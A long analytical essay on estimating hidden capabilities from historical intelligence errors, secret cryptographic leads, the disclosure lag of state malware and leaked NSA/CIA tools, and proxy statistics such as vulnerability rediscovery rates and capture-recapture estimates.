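After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium at once. One was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in its bomb project in the 1940s and then abandoned. Iraq had built large facilities for it, and Western agencies had not understood their purpose. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to make a single weapon, using reactor fuel that the inspectors already knew about.

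Later assessments commonly put Iraq one to three years from a bomb. That implies an error of several years, but nobody can check because the war stopped the programme. The count of nuclear sites is firmer evidence of the error. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, the target list at the start of the air campaign contained two such sites, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Analysts had watched for the route a modern programme would take, and inferred from slow progress there that the entire programme was slow. They also gave too much weight to inspections that found nothing wrong at places Iraq had chosen to declare.

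### Iraq in 2002

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it probably held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear judgment.

The nuclear case rested heavily on Iraqi purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. Energy Department experts correctly thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. Claims about mobile biological weapons plants came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made them up and whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question themselves.

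The American team under Charles Duelfer that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year. Searchers found some old munitions but no militarily significant stocks. Because the true stockpile was close to zero, the overestimate cannot be expressed meaningfully as a multiple of it.

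A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. In one mistake that bears directly on filtered evidence, analysts thought they saw more activity at suspected chemical sites, when the United States was only taking more satellite pictures. They also treated Iraq's failure to account for old weapons as a sign that it still had them. The commission thought the surprise of 1991 had made analysts more willing to believe in concealment, so they took an absence of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons.

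### German tanks and the German bomb

During the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured and destroyed tanks. Suppose N tanks carry the numbers 1 to N, and someone sees k of them at random, the highest being m. Below m there are m − k numbers that nobody saw, spread over k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1. The true total probably lies about one more gap above m, which gives

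N = m + m/k − 1

If five tanks carry the numbers 14, 37, 52, 71 and 80, the estimated total is 80 + 80/5 − 1 = 95. With five tanks the typical error is about 16, and it shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

In *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie compared Allied estimates of German tank production with captured German records. For August 1942, the estimate from serial numbers was 327 tanks a month, the estimate from ordinary intelligence methods was 1,550, and the records showed 342. For June 1940, the serial-number estimate was less accurate, at 169 against an actual 122, but still much closer than the ordinary estimate of 1,000.

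The serial-number method worked because German manufacturers numbered parts in sequence without realising that this revealed their output. Few hidden capabilities leave evidence that is so easy to use. The method also needs a sample that the owner hasn't filtered. The estimate will be too low if an army keeps its newest tanks away from the front, and too high if a factory skips blocks of numbers.

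The wartime finding that Germany was well behind in the race for an atomic bomb is a weaker example of skill in estimation. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues point out in *Book Review Roundtable* that the Americans became confident of it only after Allied troops had captured German scientists and laboratories. Until then, Groves and other senior officials had played down signs that Germany had no significant programme. That was reasonable, since missing a Nazi bomb would have been far worse than fearing one that didn't exist. The success therefore came mainly from access, which no invasion was going to provide in the Soviet case.

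### What separates overestimates from underestimates

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates for sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. In an early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), they found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. Policy was the main cause, but culture, organisations and institutions also contributed. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery counted nine overestimates in sixteen cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

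This seems to conflict with Bollfrass's finding that underestimates outnumber overestimates ten to one. The discrepancy may partly reflect what scholars count. If analysts exaggerate a country's progress in one tense year and underrate it in nine quiet ones, a scholar who codes each country by its most consequential error records one overestimate, while a scholar who counts estimates records nine underestimates. New evidence can also change the verdict on an estimate. In 2010 Montgomery argued that American warnings about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme had tracked Washington's worsening relations with the country, and that the claim looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern centrifuge plant. The warnings were therefore at least partly right, though policy may still have influenced them.

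Policy doesn't always push estimates up. Nancy Gallagher, a reviewer in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, suggests that the belief in slow Soviet science suited people like Groves, who wanted to compete with Moscow rather than cooperate. Policymakers also don't always get the estimate they want. In 2007 Vice President Dick Cheney pressed American analysts to conclude that Syria had a secret nuclear programme, but they stayed sceptical.

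Mirror-imaging can cause both underestimates and overestimates. It led to underestimates of the Soviet bomb and of Soviet medium-range missiles. But it also led American analysts to expect a large Soviet fleet of refuelling aircraft, because the United States would have wanted one. In 1954 they forecast up to 850 by 1959, and the Soviets never acquired more than about 70. Forecasters can ask what their own side would do in the owner's place, and then check how much of the estimate depends on the answer.

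In August 1964 American analysts could see that a Chinese test site would be ready within two months, but thought China would lack the material for its first bomb until mid-1965, according to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*. They assumed the material would come from a small plutonium reactor, but China tested a uranium bomb that October.

Worst-case reasoning is a good explanation for the ICBM overestimates, but it can also produce underestimates if analysts don't imagine a bad enough case. The "worst case" of June 1947 was too optimistic by four months because analysts took the American pace as the fastest possible.

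Analysts also seem to correct for their last mistake. Cullen Nutt, a political scientist, argues that an agency judges more quickly and on less proof if it has recently missed a programme, and demands more proof if it has recently raised a false alarm. Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, sets out Nutt's evidence. Israeli intelligence missed Libya's nuclear programme, which became public in 2003, and was then quick to suspect Syria. The CIA had much the same information about Syria but had just been wrong about Iraq. Even when Israel produced photographs from inside a Syrian reactor, American officials expressed only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

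The older cases fit this idea quite well. In 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would have at most 50 bombs in 1955. After the first Soviet nuclear test surprised it in 1949, the agency raised its forecast to 200 bombs by mid-1954. It also credited the Soviets with 25 bombs in 1950, when they had no stockpile of ready weapons. After overestimating Soviet missile numbers in the "missile gap", the agencies failed to see in the 1960s how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. Similarly, they missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then raised a false alarm about Iraqi weapons in 2002.

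But swings like these are easy to find in hindsight, and there are good counterexamples. American analysts failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet they remained sceptical of supposed links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Bakich raises this against Nutt, whose theory would predict the opposite. Miller's findings in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* also fit the theory poorly, because false alarms fell after the 1950s without a rise in the rate of misses. The Syria comparison is still the best evidence for Nutt's theory, because the two services had similar information but opposite recent failures.

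Relying on one source matters less than whether some independent observation could have shown the source to be wrong, and whether anyone looked for it. Curveball was a single source, but so was the engineer at Bitterfeld, and Pasechnik was nearly one. The engineer was right, and analysts could check his production figures against wartime aerial photographs of the plant, which agreed with them. The prewar uranium surveys misled everyone, although they looked much more scientific than any spy's report.

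Confusing industrial capacity with a working weapon has also led to both underestimates and overestimates. Groves saw that the Soviets lacked America's industry and inferred that they couldn't build a bomb. The missile estimators credited the Soviets with missiles that they could have built but didn't. Montgomery argues that foreign help with nuclear programmes is often poor and can even be counterproductive, and that Libya and Iraq both failed despite having plenty of it. Purchases of parts are therefore decent evidence that a state is trying to build a weapon, but much weaker evidence that it is close to having one.

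None of these causes reliably predicts the direction of an error, but the type of question predicts it slightly better. Estimators usually gave too late a date for when a rival would first manage something, and too high a number for weapons they already feared the rival had. There are exceptions. For example, estimators predicted the first ICBMs too early after Sputnik, and they undercounted medium-range missiles. The pattern is also drawn from a dozen famous cases after the fact, so it deserves only modest trust.

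### A rough reference class

| Case | Estimate | What existed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb (made 1948) | mid-1953 | August 1949 | about 46 months late |
| First Chinese bomb (made 1964) | material by mid-1965 | test in October 1964 | at least 8 months late |
| Iraqi bomb (made 1990) | 5–10 years away | perhaps 1–3 years away | several years late |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, January 1991 | 2 | more than 20 | over 10 times too low |
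| Soviet medium- and intermediate-range launchers (made 1960) | 250 | 709 | 2.8 times too low |
| Soviet medium bombers (made 1954–57) | about 700 | more than 1,400 in 1960 | over 2 times too low |
| Soviet heavy bombers (made 1955–57) | 700–800 | at most 150, plus 50 tankers | about 5 times too high |
| Soviet refuelling aircraft (made 1954) | up to 850 | about 70 | 12 times too high |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 (made 1960) | 50–200 | 4 | 12.5–50 times too high |
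| German tanks a month, August 1942, ordinary methods | 1,550 | 342 | 4.5 times too high |
| German tanks a month, August 1942, serial numbers | 327 | 342 | 4% too low |
| Iraqi chemical agents, 2002 | 100–500 tons | no significant stockpile | false alarm |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1980s | a suspected programme | tens of thousands of staff | scale missed |

Excluding the serial numbers, seven rows compare an estimated quantity with a known one, and their median error is a factor of about five. For a forecaster who knew as little as these estimators did, a range from one-fifth of the best guess to five times it would have contained the true value about half the time.

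That is probably too wide for ordinary estimates, because famous failures are a biased sample. Bollfrass points out in Good Authority that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures but not routine competence. An estimate of Soviet tank strength that is 10% off, for example, does not lead to an inquiry. Scholars then study the cases that left the most documents, which are often the ones that did.

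There is also a bias in the other direction. Outsiders learned the truth about these programmes through a test, a satellite, a defector, an invasion or the collapse of a state. A search of the country tends to expose a false alarm, but a programme that everyone missed, and that its owner later shut down quietly, still counts as a correct "no". The table therefore probably exaggerates the size of a typical error and leaves out an unknown number of complete misses.

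## How long secret leads in code-breaking and hacking have lasted

Weapons programmes provide little evidence of how long an owner stays ahead of public knowledge, because nobody builds the same weapons in the open. Cryptography provides better evidence, because university researchers published methods that secret teams had already found, and members of those teams later gave dates for their own work. We therefore know when the lead began and ended. Hacking tools mostly provide evidence of the disclosure lag, which is the time between a tool's creation and its public exposure. Researchers can often tell roughly when someone built a tool, but they seldom find anyone who invented the same thing independently.

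### Methods invented twice

In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote an internal report on how two people might exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. This is the basic idea of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. Ellis had no practical way of doing it. His colleague Cocks (1973) supplied one on November 20, 1973, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, using the product of two prime numbers. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, it was essentially the RSA method, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced about four years later. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea as Ellis in 1976, more than six years after his report.

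GCHQ also claims to have found the Diffie–Hellman key exchange first, in 1974, but this lead is harder to date. Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, the agency's paper from that time, describes a scheme that sends three bits for every bit of the message and seems to be a related but different method.

GCHQ published the first of six internal papers on December 16, 1997, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. Ellis had written a history of the work in 1987, shortly after he retired, but the agency decided to keep it internal, according to the history's introduction, which appears in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), a mailing-list post. By 1987, RSA had been public for ten years. GCHQ was about four years ahead of RSA, then kept the work secret for another twenty years, during which the secret gave it no technical advantage over anyone who read the journals.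 It may not have had much advantage before that either, since Ellis wrote in December 1977 that the agency was still considering possible applications.

All the GCHQ dates come from the agency itself, which gains some prestige from having been first. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* included the reasonable condition "if authentic and complete". GCHQ later released scans of Ellis's and Cocks's papers, which match the 1997 versions apart from formatting and small typing errors, and there is no good reason to think it forged them.

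A private company held the longest measured lead. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. The team already knew about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing how they treat pairs of slightly different messages, and designed DES to resist it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that IBM published the cipher without the reasons for its design because the team concluded, after discussions with the NSA, that those reasons would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

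Researchers outside IBM and the NSA discovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer published some of the ideas in 1988, the year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir followed with several papers. IBM had known of the technique since 1974, so its lead was 14 to 16 years. The NSA's lead was at least as long if it learned of the technique from IBM, and longer if it already knew.

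Coppersmith helped design the cipher and had an interest in defending it, but the cipher itself is good evidence for the account. Its tables had been public since the 1970s, and differential cryptanalysis still needs more than 10^15 bytes of specially chosen text to break it. A design is unlikely to resist an unknown attack that well by chance.

Outsiders had noticed that the reasons for the design were missing, and many suspected that IBM or the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher. Something was being hidden, but they misjudged what it was. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules from the published tables. A forecaster who sees unexplained choices in a product can reasonably infer hidden knowledge, but its purpose is much harder to infer.

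### Malware that was old but not always ahead

Flame was a spying program that used a forged certificate to pass as a Microsoft update. CWI, a Dutch research institute, dated the forgery to February 2010. Kaspersky and two other organisations announced Flame's discovery 27 months later, on May 28, 2012.

Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at CWI, examined the certificate and found that the forgers had used an unpublished variant of an attack on MD5, an old algorithm for computing short fingerprints of files. He said at the time that the design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". The variant is weak evidence of a lead, though, because Stevens and colleagues had published a comparable attack in 2007, refined it in 2008 and released working code in June 2009, eight months before the forgery.

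Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed most of the method in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. They estimated that it required about 2^49.3 basic computations, compared with 2^44.55 for the published attack, so Flame's makers did roughly 27 times as much work as they needed to. They saw expertise but no sign of superior techniques.

Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the makers were keeping something better in reserve, because there was no publicly known way at the time to detect such an attack from a single certificate, and an owner worried about revealing what it knew could have used the public code. I think the remaining uncertainty lies elsewhere.

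The makers had no lead at the time of the forgery, but they may have built their variant years before they used it. CWI thought it reasonable to suppose that development began before June 2009.

Stuxnet's lead is harder to measure. The security company VirusBlokAda reported it on June 17, 2010, and Symantec researchers later found an older version. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the older version's control servers were registered in November 2005 and that a copy was submitted to a public scanning service in November 2007. Stuxnet was therefore in use for at least 31 months before any version was discovered, and for more than five years before this one was.

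Stuxnet exploited a flaw in Windows printing that a security magazine had described in April 2009, according to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). The earliest sample known to use it dates from June 2009, and Microsoft didn't fix the flaw until September 2010. *Stuxnet Print Spooler Zero-Day Vulnerability not a Zero-Day at All* (O Murchu, 2010) dated the magazine article to late 2009. Stuxnet's makers had no demonstrable lead if the article appeared in April, but had a lead of a few months if it appeared in late 2009.

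Another flaw that Stuxnet used appeared in Fanny, a worm that the Russian security company Kaspersky dates to July 28, 2008. On November 20, less than four months later, a variant of a trojan called Zlob was using the same flaw. Nobody recognised the flaw in either program until Stuxnet was discovered in 2010. It became public, 23 months after Fanny's date, because outsiders caught a state's program. Those 23 months are how long the flaw stayed secret, but the state's lead may have been much shorter, since someone else may have had the flaw for most of that time.

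Fanny belonged to a collection of tools that Kaspersky made public in February 2015 and attributed to what it called the Equation Group. The group had registered one control server in August 2001 and others perhaps as early as 1996. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* dates the use of one early tool to around 2001 to 2004. The oldest samples dated from 2002, about thirteen years before the disclosure, but a single lead for the whole collection would mean little because it mixes flaws and methods of very different ages.

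Fast16 has the longest lag of the malware cases, at up to 20 years and 8 months. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates the malware's three main parts to June, July and August 2005 and puts it at least five years ahead of Stuxnet. That figure compares fast16's build date with Stuxnet's discovery date. Stuxnet's makers registered their first servers nine weeks after the last fast16 date, and a copy was in circulation 27 months after that date, so the real gap between the two projects may have been quite small. The gap wouldn't be a lead over the public in any case, particularly if the United States was behind both. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American.

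Most of these dates depend on timestamps, which a program's makers can fake. The timestamps in Stuxnet 0.5 mostly point to 2001, but McDonald and colleagues considered them unreliable and used the server registrations and the upload instead. Fanny's date is more believable because a copy reached Kaspersky in December 2008. Fast16 has no such early copy, but its three dates fall within twelve weeks of one another. Its central component also can't run on Windows 7 or later, which fits a program from the mid-2000s.

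### What the leaked arsenals contained

All the malware above came to light because someone noticed it, so it is a poor guide to tools that nobody noticed. Files stolen from an agency show some of the tools it had on one date, including ones that no victim ever found.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released files that seem to have come from the NSA. Motherboard reported a researcher's count of 39 exploits, tools, implants or modules, aimed at network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and several other makers. According to Security Affairs, the newest file dated from October 2013, almost three years before the release. Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware* reports that more than 300 of the files contained an unusual piece of code previously seen only in Equation Group tools. Data Center Dynamics reported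 that Cisco had confirmed two of the flaws were real.

The Shadow Brokers released Windows tools on April 14, 2017 (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017). Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, counted eight Windows flaws in the release and assumed that the theft happened in 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had fixed three of the flaws by then. It fixed another in 2014, after someone found it in use, and the other four only in 2017, after the NSA told it about them.

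Five of the eight flaws were zero-days (unknown to Microsoft) at the presumed time of the theft, but none were by the time of the release. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) truthfully reassured customers that most of the exploits were already patched. An arsenal's novelty has to be judged as of when it was copied, though, and judging the NSA's by what was patched at release would badly underrate it. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits* shows that Microsoft had fixed the last four flaws only a month before the release.

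The four late fixes suggest a lead of at least three years. But a reader of Schneier's post pointed out that nobody had *announced* an independent discovery, and other states could have made one in secret. The NSA also ended the lead itself by telling Microsoft, so nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted.

WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA files, in March 2017. According to Lawfare, dates in the files suggest that they were stolen in February or March 2016, so this snapshot was only a year old. It contained more than 8,000 documents but no code, and Defense One (2017) reported that it was hard to tell which documents described genuine zero-days. The number of documents also doesn't show how many tools there were. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, much of the technical analysis found that the tools were not particularly sophisticated and relied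 on techniques and code that many others had used.

The two agencies' files therefore give different impressions of how novel a state's tools are, perhaps partly because the thieves had access to different material. The first Shadow Brokers release covered network equipment and the later one covered Windows, and the group chose what to publish both times. None of the releases gives the total size of an arsenal, so the 39 items are a minimum for one agency and one kind of target.

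A leak can also point to tools that are not in it. The leaked NSA files included a list of names that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, so that they could avoid clashing with other states or with friendly operations. Fast16 was on that list, and the public knew the name for nine years without an explanation of it.

### The dates side by side

In the table, the lag for GCHQ and IBM starts on the date they had the idea, because the date of first use is either missing or not very meaningful. For the malware, the lag starts at the earliest evidence of a working tool or, for the Equation Group, of an active server.

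| Case | Held by | Independent public discovery | Disclosed | Lead | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | January 1970 | 1976 | December 1997 | over 6 years | 28 years |
| RSA method (GCHQ) | November 1973 | 1977 | December 1997 | about 4 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM, NSA) | 1974 | 1988–1990 | May 1994 | 14–16 years | 20 years |
| Equation Group tools | August 2001 | no single date | February 2015 | unknown | 13.5 years |
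| Fast16 | August 2005 | none known | April 2026 | unknown | up to 20.7 years |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 | none known | June 2010; this version 2013 | unknown | 2.6 years; over 5 years |
| Printing flaw in Stuxnet | June 2009 | April or late 2009 | August 2010 | none, or a few months | 1.2 years |
| Flame's forged certificate | February 2010 | 2007–2009 | May 2012 | none | 2.3 years |
| Four Windows flaws (NSA) | 2012–2013 | none known | early 2017 | at least 3 years | at least 3 years |

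The lag is a bad substitute for the lead. It would put GCHQ's lead on RSA at 24 years instead of four, and the lead of Flame's makers at more than two years when they had none.

### Correcting for cases that have not surfaced yet

The newest tool in the table is more than ten years old, but that doesn't mean states have stopped making them, because recent tools have had less time to become public. This loss of recent cases from a data set is called *right truncation*. Epidemiologists face the same problem when doctors report cases of a disease late.

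Suppose experience suggests that outsiders find 20% of tools within one year of first use, 50% within three years and 80% within six. A researcher then counts the known tools from three different start years. The correction is to divide each count by the share that outsiders should have found by now:

estimated total = known tools / share found so far

| First used | Known tools | Share found so far | Estimated total |
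|---|---|---|---|
| six years ago | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| three years ago | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| one year ago | 2 | 20% | 10 |

The corrected counts show no decline in state hacking, although the raw counts fall from 8 to 2.

But the newest estimate is much less reliable than the oldest. If there are ten tools from each year and outsiders find them independently, chance typically moves both the oldest and the newest count by about 1.3 tools. Dividing by 0.8 makes that an error of 1.6 tools in the oldest estimate, while dividing by 0.2 makes it more than 6 in the newest. One extra discovery last month would raise the newest estimate from 10 to 15.

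A worse problem is that the shares come only from tools that outsiders eventually found. Suppose states start using 10 tools a year in one world and outsiders eventually find all of them, while in another world states start using 40 and outsiders eventually find 10. If the discoveries happen at the same speed, both worlds produce counts of 8, 5 and 2. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the counts can't show which world we are in. The corrected figure of 10 estimates how many tools outsiders will eventually find, which may be far fewer than exist. Kaspersky had no doubt that the Equation Group had other tools that Kaspersky hadn't identified, and McDonald and colleagues knew of Stuxnet versions that nobody has recovered.

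The shares also change as old cases are discovered. At the end of 2012, the longest lag among the malware cases in the table was Flame's 27 months. The longest lag rose to more than thirteen years in 2015, with the Equation Group, and to about twenty in 2026, with fast16. Suppose the 80% came from ten old tools, eight of which outsiders found within six years. If five more tools from the same period are then discovered, the share falls to 8 out of 15, or 53%, and the estimate for the six-year-old group rises from 10 to 15.

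Leaks partly solve this problem, since they can include tools that outsiders would never have found. If a leak lists 30 tools that an agency was using in some year, and outsiders had already found 6 of them, the share found is 20%. Dividing a count of discovered tools by that share would correct for tools that stay hidden as well as those that surface late. This works only if the stolen files are typical of the rest, which is doubtful when a thief has reached only one server. Matching leaked tools to discovered ones is also difficult, because Kaspersky made up its own names for the Equation Group's tools.

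### What range of leads to expect

Five rows have a lead that can be roughly measured. These leads range from zero to about 16 years, with a median of about 4. The two GCHQ rows came from the same work, so the five rows cover only four separate cases. These cases show that a lead of ten years or more is possible, but they are too few to show how often one occurs.

The sample is also skewed. A lead can be measured only after the public has caught up and the owner, or someone examining its tools, has supplied a date. The sample therefore omits leads that are still running, which may include the longest. It probably also omits very short leads, because an agency has little reason to announce that it was once three months ahead of a university. For a mathematical method about which nothing else is known, a reasonable starting range is 0 to 16 years, with a best guess of around 4. For an individual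 software flaw, the lead could be anything from zero to several years, judging by the table, but the rate at which other people rediscover such flaws is better evidence.

The table doesn't show whether leads have shrunk over time. The long leads began in the 1970s, and the measured ones after 2005 are close to zero. But the 1970s cases are general methods and the later ones are particular attacks and flaws, so the difference could be due to the period, the subject or both. Flame is the fairest comparison because it also involved cryptanalysis, and in that case public researchers were ahead.

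There is a better argument for expecting shorter leads today, which is that many more outsiders are looking. When Ellis wrote his report, open research on cryptography hardly existed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* quotes a citation crediting Diffie with helping to create the whole field, and that was in 1976. If each of *k* outside groups has a yearly chance *r* of finding and publishing a method, the average lead is roughly

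lead = 1 / (k × r)

If two groups each have a 5% chance per year of making the same discovery, the lead lasts ten years on average, and with twenty such groups it lasts one year. Real groups read the same papers and tend to try the same things, so adding groups shortens the lead by less than this.

Where private firms lead, several often work on similar problems, and they hire one another's staff and have to sell products that reveal part of what they can do. This should make a 14-year lead much less likely than it was for IBM and the NSA. But the number of groups matters only if they publish. IBM was a private firm too, and it kept differential cryptanalysis quiet after talking to the NSA. If the few firms able to find something all agree to withhold it, *k* in the formula can fall back towards its 1970s value, however many researchers they employ.

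## Using public tools, exploit markets and open-weight models as indicators

Forecasters rarely have a leak or memoir that puts dates on the owner's lead in a hidden capability. Without one, they have to rely on *proxy indicators*, which are observable things that tend to change with the hidden quantity. For hacking, the usual indicators are public tools, counts and prices of software flaws, and *open-weight models*, AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run.

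### Floors, trends and lags

A proxy is safest to use as a *floor estimate*. If a free tool can break into a certain kind of network, the best hidden capability is at least that strong. Applying this floor to a particular actor also requires assuming that the actor has people who can use the tool and that the tool works outside the demonstration that made it famous.

A proxy can also show a trend if the hidden quantity grows at about the same rate as the visible one. The trend can mislead when outsiders change how they search. For example, the number of known state hacking tools can double because states made twice as many, or because security companies hired twice as many researchers.

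Adding back a lag is more ambitious. If public copies have usually appeared L months after the original, the owner is probably about L months ahead today. When the quantity doubles every d months, this gives

held level = public level × 2^(L/d)

Suppose public tools can complete attacks that would take an expert one hour, that this length doubles every 6 months, and that public tools lag the owner by 12 months. The owner can then complete four-hour attacks. If the lag is really 24 months, the estimate rises to sixteen hours, so a modest error in the lag causes a large error in the estimate. The method assumes that the lag hasn't changed and that it was measured from the day the owner first had the capability. That date is rarely known outside cryptography, so people can usually measure only the time between two public events.

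### What state hackers' use of public tools shows

State hackers often use public tools. In 2018 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand described five such tools in a joint report and noted that even the most sophisticated groups used them. MITRE keeps a public catalogue of about 150 hacking groups, many of them thought to work for governments, and links several dozen of them to Mimikatz, a free password-stealing tool. Neither source gives the share of a state's operations that use public tools, because no outsider has a full list of those operations.

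A state has good reasons to use public tools even when it has better ones. They cost nothing and don't point to a particular country, and the state loses little if a victim finds them. A capable owner saves its unpublished tools for targets it can't reach any other way, because a single discovery can ruin them. The Russian intruders who entered US government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020 used a custom program that nobody had seen before, along with Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use. An investigator who caught only the later part of the operation would have seen only a tool that anyone could buy.

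Seeing a state use public tools is therefore only weak evidence about its most advanced capabilities. Suppose a state with a secret arsenal would use only public tools in 80% of the intrusions that outsiders detect, and a state without one in 95%. One such intrusion has a likelihood ratio of 80/95, or 0.84, which lowers the probability of an arsenal from 50% to 46%. Ten of them would lower it to 15% if they were independent, but they probably aren't. All ten are likely to be intrusions into easy targets, where both kinds of state would use public tools almost every time, so one intrusion into a well-defended network could be more informative than all ten.

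The floor set by a public tool can also rise after its release, as people learn to use it. In June 2026 Lawfare reported that vulnerability researchers were getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models. It also described an OALABS Research report on a single hacker who used two commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies. Open-weight models could not yet run whole campaigns on request, but they were speeding up experts' work. State agencies employ many experts, so a test of what a model can do alone probably understates the floor for a state.

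### How often two people find the same flaw

A secret stock of software flaws shrinks whenever someone else finds and reports one. In 2017, two groups of researchers estimated how often this happens and got very different answers.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied data on more than 200 zero-day flaws from a private group that had built working attacks, or *exploits*, for them. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

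In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software, including the browsers Chrome and Firefox. They estimated that for 15% to 20% of flaws, someone else finds the same flaw within a year.

The difference greatly affects estimates of a state's arsenal. Of 100 flaws a state holds today, about 75 would still be secret after five years at RAND's rate, but only 33 to 44 at the rates Herr and colleagues found.

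Both estimates could be about right for what they measured. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, so they missed cases where another state had found it and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues looked only at flaws that people had reported, which leaves out the ones that are hardest to find. A state's best flaws are probably more like RAND's sample. But the flaws in that sample lasted 6.9 years on average, which implies that about 13% disappear each year if the rate is constant. That is higher than RAND's headline figure and closer to the estimate by Herr and colleagues. The two RAND figures come from different calculations, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

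Based on the quartiles, a forecaster can start by assuming a 50% chance that a single flaw of the kind RAND studied will stay secret for between 1.5 and 9.5 years.

That range probably needs shortening now. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on its own, and gave only selected defenders access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed flaws after the model appeared. Finders who run similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so the rates from 2017 are probably too low for flaws that such models can find, though they may still be about right for the rest.

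### Estimating how many flaws nobody has reported

The overlap between the flaws that different finders report can also help estimate how many flaws there are. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a piece of software and another finds 30, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 40, or 15%. If it was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 are also 15% of the total, so the total is 30 / 0.15 = 200. In general,

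N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number they share. The two teams know of 64 different flaws between them, which leaves about 136 that neither has found.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of flaws that both teams found, which is small. With 4 flaws in common the estimate would be 300, and with 8 it would be 150.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easy for everyone to find. If the software contains 50 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and the first team finds 20 of each kind while the second finds 15 of each, the totals are still 40 and 30. The expected overlap is 20 × 15 / 50 = 6 among the easy flaws and 20 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.3 among the hard ones. The teams will therefore typically share about six flaws and estimate that there are about 200, when there are 1,050. Because nearly all the shared flaws are easy ones, both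 teams overestimate how much of the software they have covered.

When teams specialise in different parts of the software, they find few of the same flaws even if few exist, so the estimate comes out too high. For most pairs of finders, an estimate that is too low is probably the bigger risk, because people learn from the same papers and use the same programs. The figure of 200 is therefore better treated as a low estimate than as a best guess.

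These indicators don't directly measure how many flaws a state holds. To estimate that number, a forecaster needs a source that includes hidden flaws, such as a leaked arsenal. Using the leak to correct a count of discovered tools is a form of capture-recapture, in which the leak is the second sample. The estimate will again be too low if the tools that an agency carelessly left on an exposed server are also the ones that victims find most easily.

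### Zero-days caught in attacks and the prices of exploits

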